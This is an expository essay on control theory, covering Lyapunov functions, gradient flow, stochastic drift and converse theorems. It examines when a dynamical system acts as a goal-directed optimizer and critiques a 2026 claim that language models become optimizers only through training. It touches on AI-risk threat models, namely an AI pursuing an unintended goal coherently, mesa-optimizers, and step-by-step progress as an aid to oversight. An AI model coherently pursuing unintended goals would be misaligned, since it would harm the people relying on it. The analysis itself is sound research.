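# Control-theoretic conditions for a high-dimensional dynamical system to act as a goal-directed optimizer

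## What would make a dynamical system an optimizer?

A dynamical system is anything whose present state determines its next state, or at least how likely each next state is. Examples include orbiting planets, chemical reactions and running computer programs. Control theory is the branch of engineering mathematics that studies how to make such systems behave as someone wants, such as how to keep a room at a steady temperature. An optimizer, loosely speaking, is something that makes progress toward a goal. Some dynamical systems do this reliably and many do not, and it should be possible to state the difference as a condition on the rule by which a system changes. The question drew attention in artificial intelligence in 2026, when a group of researchers argued that language models are inherently dynamical systems but become optimizers only through training, and that turning a large system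 into an optimizer is extremely hard.

### A ball in a bowl

A ball rolls along a curved track with a single low point. Predicting its motion requires two numbers: its position *x*, measured from the low point, and its velocity *v*. The pair (*x*, *v*) is the state of the system. The set of all such pairs is the state space, and its dimension is the number of coordinates needed to specify a state, here two. The state of a ball that can roll anywhere in a bowl has four coordinates, and the state of a hundred such balls has four hundred. A system is high-dimensional if specifying its state takes many numbers. As the ball moves, its state traces a curve through the state space, called its trajectory.

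The rule of change comes in two forms. In continuous time it is a vector field, which attaches to every state an arrow giving the direction and speed in which the state moves. For a ball with friction on a gentle curve, in convenient units, the field is

dx/dt = v,  dv/dt = −x − cv

where −x is the pull back toward the low point and c is a positive number for the strength of the friction. In discrete time the rule is a map, which takes the present state and returns the next one in a single jump. If the ball sinks through thick oil, its velocity dies away almost at once, the position alone is enough to describe it, and the field shrinks to dx/dt = −x. Someone who looks at the oil-bound ball once per unit of time sees a discrete map: each new position is about 0.37 times the last. Language models belong with the discrete maps. The model produces a small piece of text, takes it back in along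 with everything before it, and produces the next piece; one such run is a rollout. Because the model usually picks each piece partly at random, its map gives probabilities where the ball's gives a definite answer.

An equilibrium is a state that does not change under the system's rule. The ball at rest at the low point is at equilibrium. So is a ball balanced on a ridge, but the slightest push makes it roll away and not return. An attractor is a set of states that trajectories starting nearby approach and do not leave. It can be a single equilibrium, like the bottom of the bowl, or a loop, like the regular swing to which a pendulum clock returns after a knock. A track with two dips has two attractors, and each has a basin of attraction, the set of starting states from which the ball ends up there. For a ball with momentum, the border between the basins depends on speed as well as position,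 since a fast ball released in one dip can clear the ridge and settle in the other.

The target set is the collection of states that count as having reached the goal. Somebody has to specify this set because the mathematics of attractors doesn't determine it, and a ball can settle in a dip that is outside the set.

### The claim about language models

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked whether very capable AI systems will go wrong by consistently pursuing an unintended goal or by behaving inconsistently and pursuing nothing in particular. They mostly ran experiments to measure how much of a model's error repeats from run to run and how much varies, but they also briefly discussed theory. They write that before reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for the outcomes it produces, large language models are "dynamical systems, but not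 optimizers." Developers have to train them both to act as optimizers and to pursue what people intend, and it is unclear which of these trained properties will hold up better in more powerful systems.

Much of the worry about advanced AI concerns a system that pursues the wrong goal with steady, superhuman competence. If steady pursuit of any goal is hard to produce, that outcome becomes less likely relative to accidents. In the blog post that accompanies their paper, Hägele and colleagues describe an accident in which an AI intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down.

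Why should steady pursuit be hard to produce? Here the two texts part ways. In the blog post the authors write that the number of constraints needed for monotonic progress toward a goal, meaning progress with no backward steps, often "grows exponentially with the dimensionality of the state space". In the paper the exponential claim does not appear. There Hägele and colleagues write that the systems which act as optimizers of a fixed loss are "measure zero in the space of all dynamical ...", and that the difficulty gets worse as models grow and their effective state space expands. (A loss is a number attached to each state, lower being better. A set has measure zero if a random pick has no chance of landing in it, as a perfectly sharp dart has no chance of hitting one particular line on the board.)

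Neither text derives either statement or cites a derivation. The blog post also does not specify what counts as a constraint or which systems the word "often" covers. The paper acknowledges that it does not explore the mechanisms behind growing inconsistency, in theory or by experiment. It offers its remark about dynamical systems as one of two "motivating observations". The other is that random variation tends to build up along a trajectory unless something actively corrects it.

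Neither of the two mathematical statements implies the other. A line in a plane has measure zero, yet a single equation defines it, so a set can be vanishingly thin without many constraints. Conversely, a cube in 20 dimensions has just over a million corners. Cutting a sliver off every corner takes one constraint per corner, a number that doubles with each added dimension, but leaves nearly all of the cube. Evidence that goal-reaching systems are rare is therefore not evidence that the work of constraining them grows exponentially, or vice versa.

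The intuition is older than both texts. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, wrote in a 2023 blog post that complex systems are harder to control than simple ones. He argued that requiring a system to act only in pursuit of one well-defined goal constrains its behavior very strongly, and that this constraint should become harder to satisfy as the system grows more intelligent and so more complex. He gave this reason for doubt before an informal survey of how people rank animals, organizations and AI models for intelligence and coherence. His argument included no dimension count or rate of growth. The wording became much more exact between 2023 and 2026, but no published argument accompanied the change.

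### Four meanings of "optimizer"

The claim is also hard to test as it stands because "optimizer" has at least four meanings in this literature, ranging roughly from weak to strong. A system can qualify under one but not the next.

In the weakest sense, an optimizer is a system that reaches a small target set from a wide basin. A ball rolling in a bowl qualifies, with the bottom of the bowl as its target. It can take any route, so it may overshoot the bottom, climb the far side and come back, perhaps many times. Contraction analysis, which concerns trajectories that draw together, is relevant to whether a system reaches its target. Viability theory is too, but it deals with systems in which something chooses actions, so it can be used to determine whether any sequence of choices would reach the target. A language model's rollout should at least reach a target set in this sense to count as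 optimization.

A stricter definition requires that a loss specified in advance decrease at every step. This is the "monotonic progress" of the blog post, and it is the sense that matters for the exponential claim and for any attempt to get around that claim through special structure. Lyapunov functions are the standard tool for proving this kind of progress. Whether the ball meets the definition depends on the loss. It doesn't if the loss is its height, which goes down, up and down again. If the loss is its energy, ½x² + ½v², the rate of change is −cv², which is negative whenever the ball is moving, so the ball meets the definition except for an instant at each turning point.

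The condition "named in advance" matters because, given any finished trajectory, one can claim that the system was optimizing for that exact outcome all along. *Defining optimization*, a statement of a research problem in agent foundations (the mathematical study of what agents are), lists this among the cases a good definition has to deal with, but does not consider it a serious threat. Without the condition, the question becomes whether every dynamical system optimizes something, which is a different test and much easier to pass.

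Gradient flow is a stricter condition still, in which the system always moves straight down the slope of one fixed loss. The ball in oil does this: its height is ½x², the slope of the height is x, and the ball moves at −x. The ordinary rolling ball does not, because gradient flow on its energy would be dx/dt = −x and dv/dt = −v, whereas a ball's position changes at rate v. Even a small change can stop a system from being a gradient flow. If every arrow of a gradient flow in a round two-dimensional bowl is turned by one degree, the loss still falls everywhere outside the bottom and every trajectory still arrives there, now along a spiral, but the field is no longer the gradient flow of any loss. A proof that exact gradient flows are rare would therefore leave open whether systems that go steadily downhill are rare. The paper's phrase "act as optimizers of a fixed loss" leaves unclear which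 of the two the measure-zero remark is about, so any test of that remark has to try both, and the weaker reaching sense as well. The same authors' experiment on small models trained to imitate an optimizer is closest to the gradient sense, because the training data came from steepest descent on a known loss.

In the strongest sense, an optimizer has some internal representation of the available options and of an objective, compares the options by that objective, and acts on the result. A chess program that examines thousands of continuations before it moves is a standard example. In *Selection vs Control*, Abram Demski (2019) argued that people had been using one word for two different processes. In selection, a process tries or evaluates many candidates and keeps a good one; in control, a process has only one run at the world and must steer it, as a thermostat does. Demski was replying to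 work on "mesa-optimizers", trained models that are themselves optimizers, and noted that this work considered only selection and explicitly excluded control. Hägele and colleagues also use the term "mesa-optimizer" for their imitation experiment. But a model can learn to reproduce the steps of steepest descent without weighing any alternatives, so success at the task would show gradient-like behavior but not whether the model searches internally.

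The meanings are ordered from weak to strong by how much an observer must know about the mechanism. Trajectories are enough to check reaching, while gradient flow requires knowing the whole vector field, and search requires examining the parts and what they represent. A stronger meaning does not always imply the weaker ones. Gradient flow implies descent in continuous time, but a discrete step can be too long and land higher up the opposite slope. Descent does not imply reaching, since the loss may fall forever by smaller and smaller amounts and level off short of the goal, or the system may stop in a shallow local minimum. Search does not imply descent, since a searching system may deliberately accept a setback, as when the chess program gives up its queen to force mate. Control theory is mostly about the first three meanings, so its theorems can show that a system will reach some state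 without showing that any part of it searched for a way there.

### Flint's optimizing systems

*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) gives the most careful statement of the weakest meaning of "optimizer". It defines an optimizing system as one that tends to evolve toward a target set of configurations from anywhere in a larger set, its basin of attraction, and that keeps doing so when disturbed along the way. Flint applies the definition to whole physical systems, which include both whatever does the optimizing and whatever is optimized. For example, a building crew shut in with its materials and a blueprint is an optimizing system, because the crew will rebuild a wall that is knocked down overnight. A tree is also an optimizing system, though it can't be divided into a part that optimizes and a part that is optimized.

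Some systems do not qualify as optimizers. If one billiard ball is moved while the others are in motion, the balls come to rest in a different arrangement. A nudged satellite settles into a new orbit and does not tend to return to the old one. Later in the essay, Flint lists a satellite's orbit as an example of a limit cycle, a looping attractor, but his earlier classification is correct because an attracting loop pulls disturbed trajectories back and an ideal orbit does not. A capped bottle of water fails for another reason. The water stays inside, but the target set is no smaller than the basin, and a molecule placed outside the bottle does not end up inside.

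Flint's leading example is a short program that finds the square root of two. It starts from a guess *x* and repeatedly moves the guess down the slope of (x² − 2)², in steps of 0.001 times the slope. If someone overwrites the guess while the program runs, it still arrives at the same answer, which is very unusual for software. Flint says the basin includes every number the computer can represent, which is too broad. A guess of exactly zero never moves because the slope there is zero. A guess of −1 goes to minus the square root of two. Above about 22.4, each step overshoots by more than the last and the guess diverges. Any start between zero and roughly 15.8 reaches the right answer, so the program still easily qualifies as an optimizer, but its basin is limited. Flint acknowledges that basins in general have limits, and this example shows that they are easy to misjudge even in one dimension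 when the whole update rule is known.

A review posted beneath the essay makes two criticisms. The first is that the clause about disturbances is redundant, because a system that stays inside the basin after a push still heads for the target by definition. This is correct for a single push to the state, but less clearly so for a long series of small ones, which can together move a system out of its basin even if no single push would. A language model that samples at random receives something like a push at every step. The second criticism is that the definition leaves out learning. According to the reviewer, an agent can steer any of a whole class of worlds toward an outcome without knowing beforehand which one it is in, whereas an optimizing system only has to do this in its own world. *Defining optimization* takes a compatible view, accepting that anything with an attractor counts as an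 optimizer, even if it is uninteresting, and treating the narrower class of agents as the interesting one. It also states that no formal definition of an optimizing system is generally accepted.

The deepest objection is that some optimization seems to have no trajectory for the definition to apply to. Suppose a program receives the formula for a bowl-shaped function, differentiates it symbolically, solves for the point where the slope is zero, and prints that point. This looks like a clear case of optimization, yet it involves no series of improving guesses. The computation still has a trajectory, however, because the computer passes through a sequence of physical states as it runs. The basin can be every possible content of the memory cell where the answer will go, and the target can be the correct answer in that cell.

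The reply works, but critics quickly noticed that it also makes a program that prints 7 whatever its input an optimizing system for "the cell contains 7", and does the same for every deterministic program that prints anything. One way to distinguish the symbolic solver from these programs is to count the input formula as part of the state and to fix the target beforehand as "the cell contains the lowest point of whatever function came in". The solver reaches that target for a huge range of inputs, while the program that prints 7 almost never does. Reaching, like descent, is therefore a trivial condition unless the goal is named in advance. A language model that answers a question in a single word resembles the solver in that one short trajectory contains almost nothing to examine, so a judgment about it has to rest on how the answer changes across many questions.

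The choice of state space needs the same care. Adding a thousand dummy coordinates to any system, with a rule that resets them all to zero at every step, extends the basin through a thousand extra dimensions but leaves the target set as small as before. If optimization is measured by the ratio of the basin's size to the target set's, the system then counts as a far more powerful optimizer, although its behavior in the original coordinates is unchanged. Comparisons between systems of different dimensions therefore mean little unless the coordinates describe something that matters to the goal.

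Even with the states and the target fixed, Flint's definition gives no procedure for checking that a system meets it. Applying it directly would require following the trajectory from each of the infinitely many points in the basin. We need a test that uses only the rule of change at each state to guarantee where every trajectory will end.

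## When does a Lyapunov function guarantee progress toward a goal?

In his doctoral memoir of 1892, Aleksandr Lyapunov gave a test for whether a system moves toward a target. The test assigns a number V to every state and checks whether V decreases as the system evolves. If V is lowest at the target and decreases everywhere else, it is a Lyapunov function, and we can tell where the trajectories end without computing them.

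### Lyapunov's direct method

Take a flow dx/dt = f(x) whose target is the single state x = 0. The method needs a smooth function V that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else in some region around it, and falling at every state of that region except the target. The chain rule turns the last condition into a calculation:

dV/dt = (slope of V along x₁) × f₁(x) + … + (slope of V along xₙ) × fₙ(x) < 0

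The right-hand side depends only on the present state. For a discrete map, which sends x to f(x), the condition is V(f(x)) < V(x). Under these conditions, every trajectory that starts close enough to the target stays close and converges to it. For the ball in oil, where dx/dt = −x, the function V = x² satisfies the condition, since dV/dt = −2x².

*Lyapunov Theory for Discrete Time Systems* (Bof, Carli and Schenato, 2018) gives the proof for maps, which has two parts. The first shows that trajectories stay in a bounded set. Suppose the states with V at or below some level c form a bounded set inside the region where V falls. A trajectory that starts in this set can't leave, because V would have to rise. The second part shows that V approaches zero. V keeps falling and can't go below zero, so it must approach some limit. If that limit were above zero, the trajectory would stay forever in a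 closed, bounded shell that excludes the target. The fall per step has a positive minimum on that shell, so enough steps would carry V below the supposed limit, which is a contradiction.

This prevents V from leveling off above its value at the goal, provided the trajectory stays bounded. If the trajectory goes to infinity, V can decrease by smaller and smaller amounts and approach a positive limit. A guarantee for every starting state therefore also requires V to grow without limit in all directions.

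The trap requirement is easy to overlook in discrete time. Flint's square-root program replaces a guess x by x − 0.004x(x² − 2). With V = (x − √2)², each step multiplies the gap between x and √2 by 1 − 0.004x(x + √2). This factor is between −1 and 1 for every guess between zero and about 21.6, so V falls throughout that range. But a guess of 20 jumps to about −11.8, and the program then settles at −√2, even though the jump reduced V from 345 to 176. The set of states with V ≤ 345 is not a trap because it includes many negative guesses, where V need not fall. The largest trap that this V provides runs only from zero to 2.83, although the true basin runs to nearly 16.

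Lyapunov functions often certify only part of a basin, as this one does. A different V may certify more, and so may a separate proof that trajectories can't leave a region. Here the map sends every guess between zero and nearly 16 to a value between zero and 6.2, so no such guess ever leaves the interval, and the same V is then enough to prove that it reaches the goal.

### LaSalle's extension

The rolling ball with friction fails the strict test if V is its energy, because the energy stops falling for an instant at each turning point. Joseph LaSalle's invariance principle handles such cases. Mei and Bullo (2017), in *LaSalle Invariance Principle for Discrete-time Dynamical Systems*, date it to the 1950s and note that most textbooks treat only flows, though the principle also holds for continuous maps.

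If no trajectory can leave a closed, bounded region, and V never rises there, then every trajectory in the region approaches the largest set of states in which the system could stay forever with V constant. This set excludes states where V is momentarily constant but later falls. For the ball, V is constant only when v = 0. A ball at rest anywhere but the bottom starts moving again, so the set contains only the state of rest at the bottom, and the ball must end up there.

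Epidemiologists use LaSalle's principle in the same way. *A survey on Lyapunov functions for epidemic compartmental models* describes a proof with V = ½I², where I measures the infected part of the population. Because V depends only on I, its decrease shows only that the infection dies out. The proof requires LaSalle's principle to show that the rest of the population also settles into the disease-free state.

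On a track with two dips, the remaining states are those where the ball is at rest in either dip or on the ridge between them. LaSalle's principle then guarantees that the ball comes to rest, but not where. If the target is one particular dip, the proof has to start from a smaller region, such as the states around that dip with too little energy to clear the ridge.

Sometimes a better choice of V makes the extension unnecessary. With friction c = 1, let V = x² + xv + v². The chain rule gives dV/dt = −x² − xv − v² = −V. V therefore falls even at the turning points, where energy momentarily stops falling, so it shows that the ball makes progress the whole time.

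### Arrival and speed

A system that is guaranteed to converge to its target may still take a very long time to get close. V = x² is a Lyapunov function for both dx/dt = −x and dx/dt = −x³, and both systems converge to zero from every starting point. Starting from 1, the first gets within 0.01 of zero in 4.6 units of time and the second in about 5,000. To get within 0.001, the first needs 6.9 units and the second about 500,000.

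In the second system, V does not fall in proportion to its own value. The stronger condition that requires this is dV/dt ≤ −αV for a flow, with α positive, or V(f(x)) ≤ βV(x) for a map, with β below 1. V then shrinks at least exponentially. If V also lies between two fixed multiples of the squared distance to the target, so does the distance. *LILAD* (Jena, Li and Xie, 2025), which presents a method for learning stable models from data, restates the classical result for maps that the distance after k steps is at most m·e^(−αk) times the starting distance. The constant m can be well above 1, so even with an exponential guarantee the system can first move far away from the target.

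For gradient flow the natural candidate for V is the loss itself, or more exactly its excess f(x) − f* over the lowest value f*. The excess falls at a rate equal to the squared length of the gradient, the vector of slopes. An exponential rate therefore follows if the gradient is long enough wherever the excess is large:

½‖∇f(x)‖² ≥ μ(f(x) − f*) for some μ > 0 and every x

This is the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality, which Boris Polyak and Stanisław Łojasiewicz each published in 1963. Under it, the excess shrinks at least as fast as e^(−2μt). *Linear Convergence of Gradient and Proximal-Gradient Methods Under the Polyak-Łojasiewicz Condition* (Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt, 2016) gives a two-line proof of the corresponding result for gradient descent, the discrete version. If L bounds how fast the gradient can change from point to point, and each step is 1/L times the gradient, then each step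 lowers the loss by at least ‖∇f‖²/(2L). By the inequality, this decrease is at least μ/L times the excess, so each step multiplies the excess by at most 1 − μ/L.

A loss can satisfy the inequality without being bowl-shaped. Karimi and colleagues give the example x² + 3 sin²x, a parabola with ripples, which satisfies it with μ = 1/32. Its gradient changes at a rate of at most 8, so each step is guaranteed to remove at least 1/256 of the excess loss, enough to halve it about every 177 steps. The inequality rules out any flat spot above the minimum, because the left side would be zero there and the right side would not. Without a condition of this kind, gradient descent can approach the optimum arbitrarily slowly even on a smooth convex function, according to a theorem by Yurii Nesterov cited in *Mathematics of Data Science (2026)*.

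Ten years after their paper, Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt (2026), in *The Polyak-Łojasiewicz Paper*, went through the criticisms it had attracted. The constant μ can be so small that the exponential rate is useless for any realistic number of steps. They know of no simple way to check the inequality for a given function, and the sum of two functions that satisfy it may not satisfy it. It also can't hold everywhere for the standard losses used to train neural networks, which have flat spots that are not global minima, although several groups have proved local versions. (The moving state in that case is the network's weights during training, not the text of a rollout.)

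They also give a two-dimensional example, nicknamed the "toilet flush", in which the downhill direction can point away from the optimum. Gradient descent on this well-behaved loss still converges to the optimum at an exponential rate, but its distance from the optimum can increase along the way.

### Progress depends on the measure

A system with two variables shows how large the disagreement between measures can be:

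dx₁/dt = −x₁ + 10x₂,  dx₂/dt = −x₂

The goal is the origin. Each coordinate would decay to zero on its own, but x₂ also pushes x₁ upward at a rate of 10x₂. From the starting state (0, 1), the solution is x₁ = 10t·e^(−t) and x₂ = e^(−t). The distance from the origin starts at 1, dips by half a percent, then climbs to about 3.7 at time 1, so distance alone would suggest that the system is moving quickly away from its goal. The distance doesn't return to 1 until time 3.6.

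Now take

V = 0.5x₁² + 5x₁x₂ + 25.5x₂²

V is positive everywhere except the origin, since it equals 0.5(x₁ + 5x₂)² + 13x₂². The chain rule gives dV/dt = −(x₁² + x₂²), so V falls at every state except the goal. V starts at 25.5 and has dropped to about 17 when the distance to the goal peaks.

Some valid Lyapunov functions guarantee faster progress than others. With this V, one can prove only that V halves within 18 units of time, although from (0, 1) it actually halves in 1.3. If x₁ is measured in units ten times as large, the ordinary squared distance becomes W = (x₁/10)² + x₂², and dW/dt ≤ −W everywhere, so W halves at least once every 0.7 units of time. Changing the units of one coordinate removes the detour, so any claim that a system is moving away from its goal needs care.

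Gradient descent with momentum, a method used in practice, can also move away from the optimum before converging. Each step adds a fraction of the previous step to the usual downhill move, so the method behaves like a heavy ball. Danilova, Kulakova and Polyak (2018), in *Non-monotone Behavior of the Heavy Ball Method*, studied it on quadratic losses, with the step size and momentum fraction tuned for the fastest eventual convergence. When the steepest curvature of the loss is 10,000 times the gentlest, the distance to the optimum from some starting points, with no initial momentum, grows at least 18-fold before it shrinks, and the loss grows more than 300-fold.

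They then constructed a quantity that does fall. In continuous time it is the loss plus a multiple of the squared velocity, the same energy as for the rolling ball. In discrete time it is

f(xₖ) − f* + ((1 − αL)/(2α))·‖xₖ − xₖ₋₁‖²

The Lyapunov function never rises if α is below 1/L and β is at most √(1 − αL). Under the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality and a slightly tighter limit on β, it shrinks by a factor of 1 − αμ per step. Under these limits, the loss can still go up and down during a run that starts from rest, but it never exceeds its starting value.

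The result doesn't cover the tuned step size that caused the problem in the example, because that step size is almost four times the limit. But some measure must still fall at that step size. On a quadratic loss, momentum is a linear map acting on the current and previous positions together, and Bof and colleagues prove that every linear map whose trajectories all converge has a quadratic Lyapunov function.

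### Remaining cost

In the two-variable example, V falls at a rate of exactly x₁² + x₂², so its value at any state is the squared distance from the origin, integrated over time along the rest of the system's path. Starting from (0, 1), this total is 25.5. Bof and colleagues construct V the same way for linear maps, by summing a penalty over all future steps.

Optimal control, the study of how to choose actions at the lowest total cost, applies the idea to systems that involve choices. Suppose every step outside the target costs something and staying at the target is free. Let V(x) be the total cost still to pay from state x when every choice is the best available. If that total is finite, then along the best route

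V(next state) = V(present state) − cost of this step

so V falls at every step, whatever the route looks like. A driver who goes south for ten minutes to join a northbound motorway gets further from a destination in the north, but the remaining travel time drops by ten minutes. Likewise, the chess program's queen sacrifice brings down the number of moves left to mate. A search that finds the best route therefore does imply descent, if the measure is remaining cost.

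The identity holds only when costs are undiscounted. Reinforcement learning often gives later costs less weight, and then V can rise because a large cost is getting closer.

Computing the exact remaining cost is usually infeasible. Tedrake (2024) notes in *Underactuated Robotics* that optimal control problems are hard to solve for nonlinear systems, and that in many cases any controller guaranteed to accomplish the task is good enough. Lyapunov's conditions suit this weaker goal because V only has to decrease and need not equal the lowest possible cost.

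No general method exists for finding a Lyapunov function V. Converse theorems guarantee that stable systems have one, but they don't provide a usable formula. Engineers try energies, quadratic forms and other candidates suggested by the system's structure. A search restricted to polynomials can fail even when the system's equations are polynomial and every trajectory converges.

*SLyM* (Fu, Li and You, 2026) uses a small language model to propose which terms V should contain, such as x₁² or x₁x₂, from the system's equations. A convex optimization program then fits the coefficients, and a separate stage checks the result. The method found acceptable functions for 92 of 109 systems from the control literature and 326 of 600 synthetic ones, while the best competing method found them for 68 and 174. The synthetic systems had at most five equations, and the checks combined formal verification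 with numerical tests, so not every success is proven.

One of the systems is the rolling ball with friction c = 1, on a track whose pull weakens farther out. The published Lyapunov function for it has eight terms with fitted decimal coefficients. SLyM returned x₁² + x₁x₂ + x₂², the same expression that works for the ordinary ball.

### When progress is only true on average

If a system moves partly at random, as a sampling language model does, V may rise at some steps no matter how well it is chosen. The drift condition therefore requires only that, from every state outside the target and regardless of history, the expected value of V after the next step be lower than its current value. This expectation averages over the randomness of one step, not over states, because a system that improves from most states but tends to get worse from a few could still get stuck among those few.

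Suppose V is never negative, is zero exactly on the target, and falls by at least ε per step on average. The additive drift theorem then bounds the expected time until the system first arrives:

expected arrival time ≤ V(0)/ε

where V(0) is the value at the start. Kötzing (2024), in *Theory of Stochastic Drift*, explains it with a lottery winner who has a million dollars and spends 10,000 a day on average. The money lasts 100 days on average, even if the winner gambles and comes home richer on some days.

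Lengler (2017) gives a short version of the proof in *Drift Analysis*. At each time t, the expected value of V drops by at least ε times the probability that the system has not yet arrived. The sum of these probabilities over all times is the expected arrival time, and the total drop can't exceed V(0), so the expected arrival time is at most V(0)/ε. Researchers on evolutionary algorithms, which improve a candidate solution by random mutation and selection, made the theorem popular in the 2000s. Lengler notes that others had proved it decades earlier and that some neighboring fields call it the Lyapunov function method.

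The requirement that V never go negative is essential. Kötzing describes a process that starts at 1 and at each step either stays put or, with a probability of 1 in 100, drops to −99. It falls by 1 per step on average, so applying the theorem while ignoring this requirement would predict arrival after one step. The actual wait averages 100 steps, because the average decrease comes entirely from a rare drop far past the target.

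A walker starts 100 steps from home and at each step moves toward home with probability 0.6 and away from it with probability 0.4. Let V be the number of steps from home. V falls by 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 per step on average, so the expected arrival time is at most 100/0.2 = 500 steps. A matching lower bound, which holds when the steps are not too large, makes it exactly 500. On average, 300 of those steps are toward home and 200 are away from it. The walker is certain to arrive, and the arrival time is fairly predictable, with a standard deviation of about 110 steps. The chance that the walker ever gets ten steps further from home than at the start is under 2%.

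If the walker keeps moving after reaching home but can't go past it, the walker spends a third of the remaining time at home and nearly 99% within ten steps of home. The drift theorem covers only the first arrival, but in this case the same bias also keeps the walker close.

The size of the bias matters much more than the presence of errors:

| Chance of a right step | What happens from 100 steps away |
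|---|---|
| 60% | Certain arrival, after 500 steps on average |
| 51% | Certain arrival, after 5,000 steps on average |
| 50% | Certain arrival, but the average time is infinite |
| 49% | Arrival with a probability of about 2% |

When progress is easier far from the target than close to it, a second theorem gives a better bound. Suppose V is either zero or at least 1, and that it falls on average by at least a fraction δ of its present value. The multiplicative drift theorem, which Doerr, Johannsen and Winzen introduced, then gives

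expected arrival time ≤ (1 + ln V(0))/δ

The multiplicative theorem is the random counterpart of exponential decrease. Kötzing applies it to a collector who receives one random coupon a day and wants all n colors. With X colors missing, the chance of a new one is X/n, so δ = 1/n. For 50 colors the bound is about 246 days. The additive theorem gives a bound of 2,500 days because it is based on the slow progress of the last coupon throughout. The multiplicative theorem also shows that the chance of needing more than (k + ln V(0))/δ steps is at most e^(−k).

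The bound also depends on the choice of V. In another of Kötzing's examples, a process starts in state 2 and the goal is state 0. From state 2 it jumps to 0 with probability 0.99 and otherwise moves to state 1, from which it reaches 0 with a probability of only 0.01 per step. State 1 is therefore 100 steps from the goal on average and state 2 only two, even though state 1 has the lower label. If the labels are used as V, the additive theorem gives a bound of 200 steps from state 2. Setting V = 2 for state 2 and V = 100 for state 1 gives a bound of two steps, which is the exact expected time.

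Those better values are the expected arrival times. Kötzing proves that for any process with a fixed rule and finite expected arrival times, the expected time remaining falls by exactly 1 per step on average. This expected time is the random version of remaining cost, with each step costing 1. Kötzing calls the result "completely useless" for applying a drift theorem, because one would already need the arrival time to prove a bound on it.

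### The demand for monotonic progress

In their blog post, Hägele and colleagues count the constraints needed for monotonic progress toward a goal, but this count is undefined until the measure of progress is specified. If the measure is distance to the goal, the two-variable system fails even though it reaches the goal from every starting state, so the count would overstate how hard it is to build a system that reaches its goal. If any measure is allowed, that system passes, and so does any deterministic system that reaches its target in finitely many steps, because the number of steps remaining falls each time. Monotonic progress is therefore a stricter requirement than reaching the goal only when the measure is fixed independently of how the system behaves.

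Requiring a system to reduce a fixed loss at every step can help with oversight. An observer can then check each step as it happens, and may have no other way to tell a detour from a failure. But a system can be very good at reaching goals without this monotonic progress.

Requiring V to fall at every step is too strict for random systems, even when V is well chosen. The walker above always gets home, but the chance of getting there without a single wrong step is 0.6¹⁰⁰, or about one in 10²². For reliable arrival, V needs to fall by enough on average from each state. This condition is one inequality per state, regardless of the number of coordinates, but finding V and checking the inequality everywhere may still take more work as the dimension grows.

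The expected time does grow exponentially if errors can't be repaired. If each wrong step sends the walker back to the start, getting home takes 100 right steps in a row, and the expected time rises from 500 steps to about 4 × 10²². This growth comes from the length of the task, not the dimension of the state space, and it disappears when a wrong step undoes only about as much progress as a right step makes.

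## Does every dynamical system optimize something?

Finding a Lyapunov function for a system is a way to prove that the system makes progress toward its target. Nearly every system that settles down has such a function if the observer can choose it after studying the system. This makes it seem easy to call a system an optimizer, and it raises the problem of distinguishing a goal from a function that the observer fitted afterwards.

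### Converse theorems

An equilibrium is asymptotically stable if trajectories that start near it stay near it and converge to it. Lyapunov's test uses a function V to prove that an equilibrium is asymptotically stable. A converse theorem guarantees that an asymptotically stable equilibrium has such a V. Lyapunov proved the converse for linear systems. Kellett (2015), in *Classical Converse Theorems in Lyapunov's Second Method*, credits José Luis Massera with the first general converse for asymptotic stability, published in 1949.

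Massera's V works like a bill. Charge the system at every moment for its distance from the target, and let V be the total it still has to pay:

V(x) = ∫₀^∞ α(distance from the target at time t, starting from x) dt

This is again the remaining cost, here for a system with no control inputs, so V falls at the rate α(present distance). The remaining time would be a simpler cost, but most flows approach their target without reaching it, so that time is infinite.

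The function α has to be chosen so that its integral over time along each trajectory is finite. For the system dx/dt = −x³, choosing α = x² gives an infinite integral from any nonzero starting state, because the state approaches zero too slowly. With α = x⁴, the integral starting from x is x²/2, which is a valid Lyapunov function. Massera showed that some suitable α always exists.

In the summer of 1955, Jaroslav Kurzweil and Massera each submitted a proof that V can be made infinitely differentiable even if the system's rule is only continuous. Kurzweil also covered rules that allow several trajectories from the same state, by taking the largest total penalty among them. Lin, Sontag and Wang (1996) extended the result to systems with parameters that vary unpredictably within bounds, and to unbounded target sets.

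A total penalty of this kind, added up along a trajectory, can even identify the whole basin of attraction. Vladimir Zubov's method converts this total into a function that stays below 1 inside the basin and approaches 1 at the edge. For dx/dt = −x + x³, whose basin runs from −1 to 1, one such function is x².

These theorems hold for any number of coordinates, so Hägele and colleagues' exponential count can't be a count of what a stable system needs in order to have some measure of steady progress.

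But the theorems give very little information about what a system is for. Massera's V is an integral along the system's trajectories, so computing it requires already knowing them, which Lyapunov's test was meant to avoid. V is also far from unique. For a stable linear system, every positive quadratic integrand gives a different quadratic V, and choosing an integrand in n dimensions means choosing n(n+1)/2 numbers, which is three in two dimensions and 5,050 in a hundred. The system decreases all of these functions at once, and nothing in its behavior identifies one of them as the goal.

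Even gradient flow becomes cheap if the observer can also choose how to measure distance. "Steepest" means the largest drop per unit of distance, so it depends on the map. Surace, Pfister and colleagues (2018), in *On the choice of metric in gradient-based theories of brain function*, imagine a hiker whose hotelier supplies a sheared map, and who therefore plans a different "steepest" route up the same mountain. Wherever V falls, the system's motion is less than 90 degrees from the ordinary downhill direction, and some stretching and shearing of distances makes that motion the steepest one. Every system with a Lyapunov function is therefore a gradient flow of it in some geometry, at least away from equilibria. (At an equilibrium the trick can fail. If trajectories spiral in at a steady rate, no smooth measure of distance works at the center.)

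Surace and colleagues warned neuroscientists, who often propose that synapses change by gradient descent on some cost, that the path depends on how distance is measured. In one of their examples, the cost is (x − 1)² and x starts at 2. After half a unit of time, gradient descent on x has reached x = 1.37, while gradient descent on √x has reached x = 1.01. So saying that a system does gradient descent predicts little until someone has independent grounds for choosing a measure of distance.

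### Conley's decomposition

Many systems never settle at an equilibrium. In 1978 Charles Conley proved a theorem that covers them too, provided the state space is compact (in ordinary coordinates, bounded and including its edges). The theorem divides the state space into a part where the system can return to an earlier state and a part where a single function steadily decreases.

A state is chain recurrent if the system can return to it with the help of nudges, no matter how small the nudges must be or how long the system must run undisturbed between them. *Recurrent sets and Lyapunov functions* (Bernardi, Sensi and Wiseman, 2026) compares this to following an orbit whose positions are known only to finite accuracy. Conley's theorem states that there is a single continuous function that is constant along every trajectory in the chain recurrent set and strictly decreases along every other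 trajectory.

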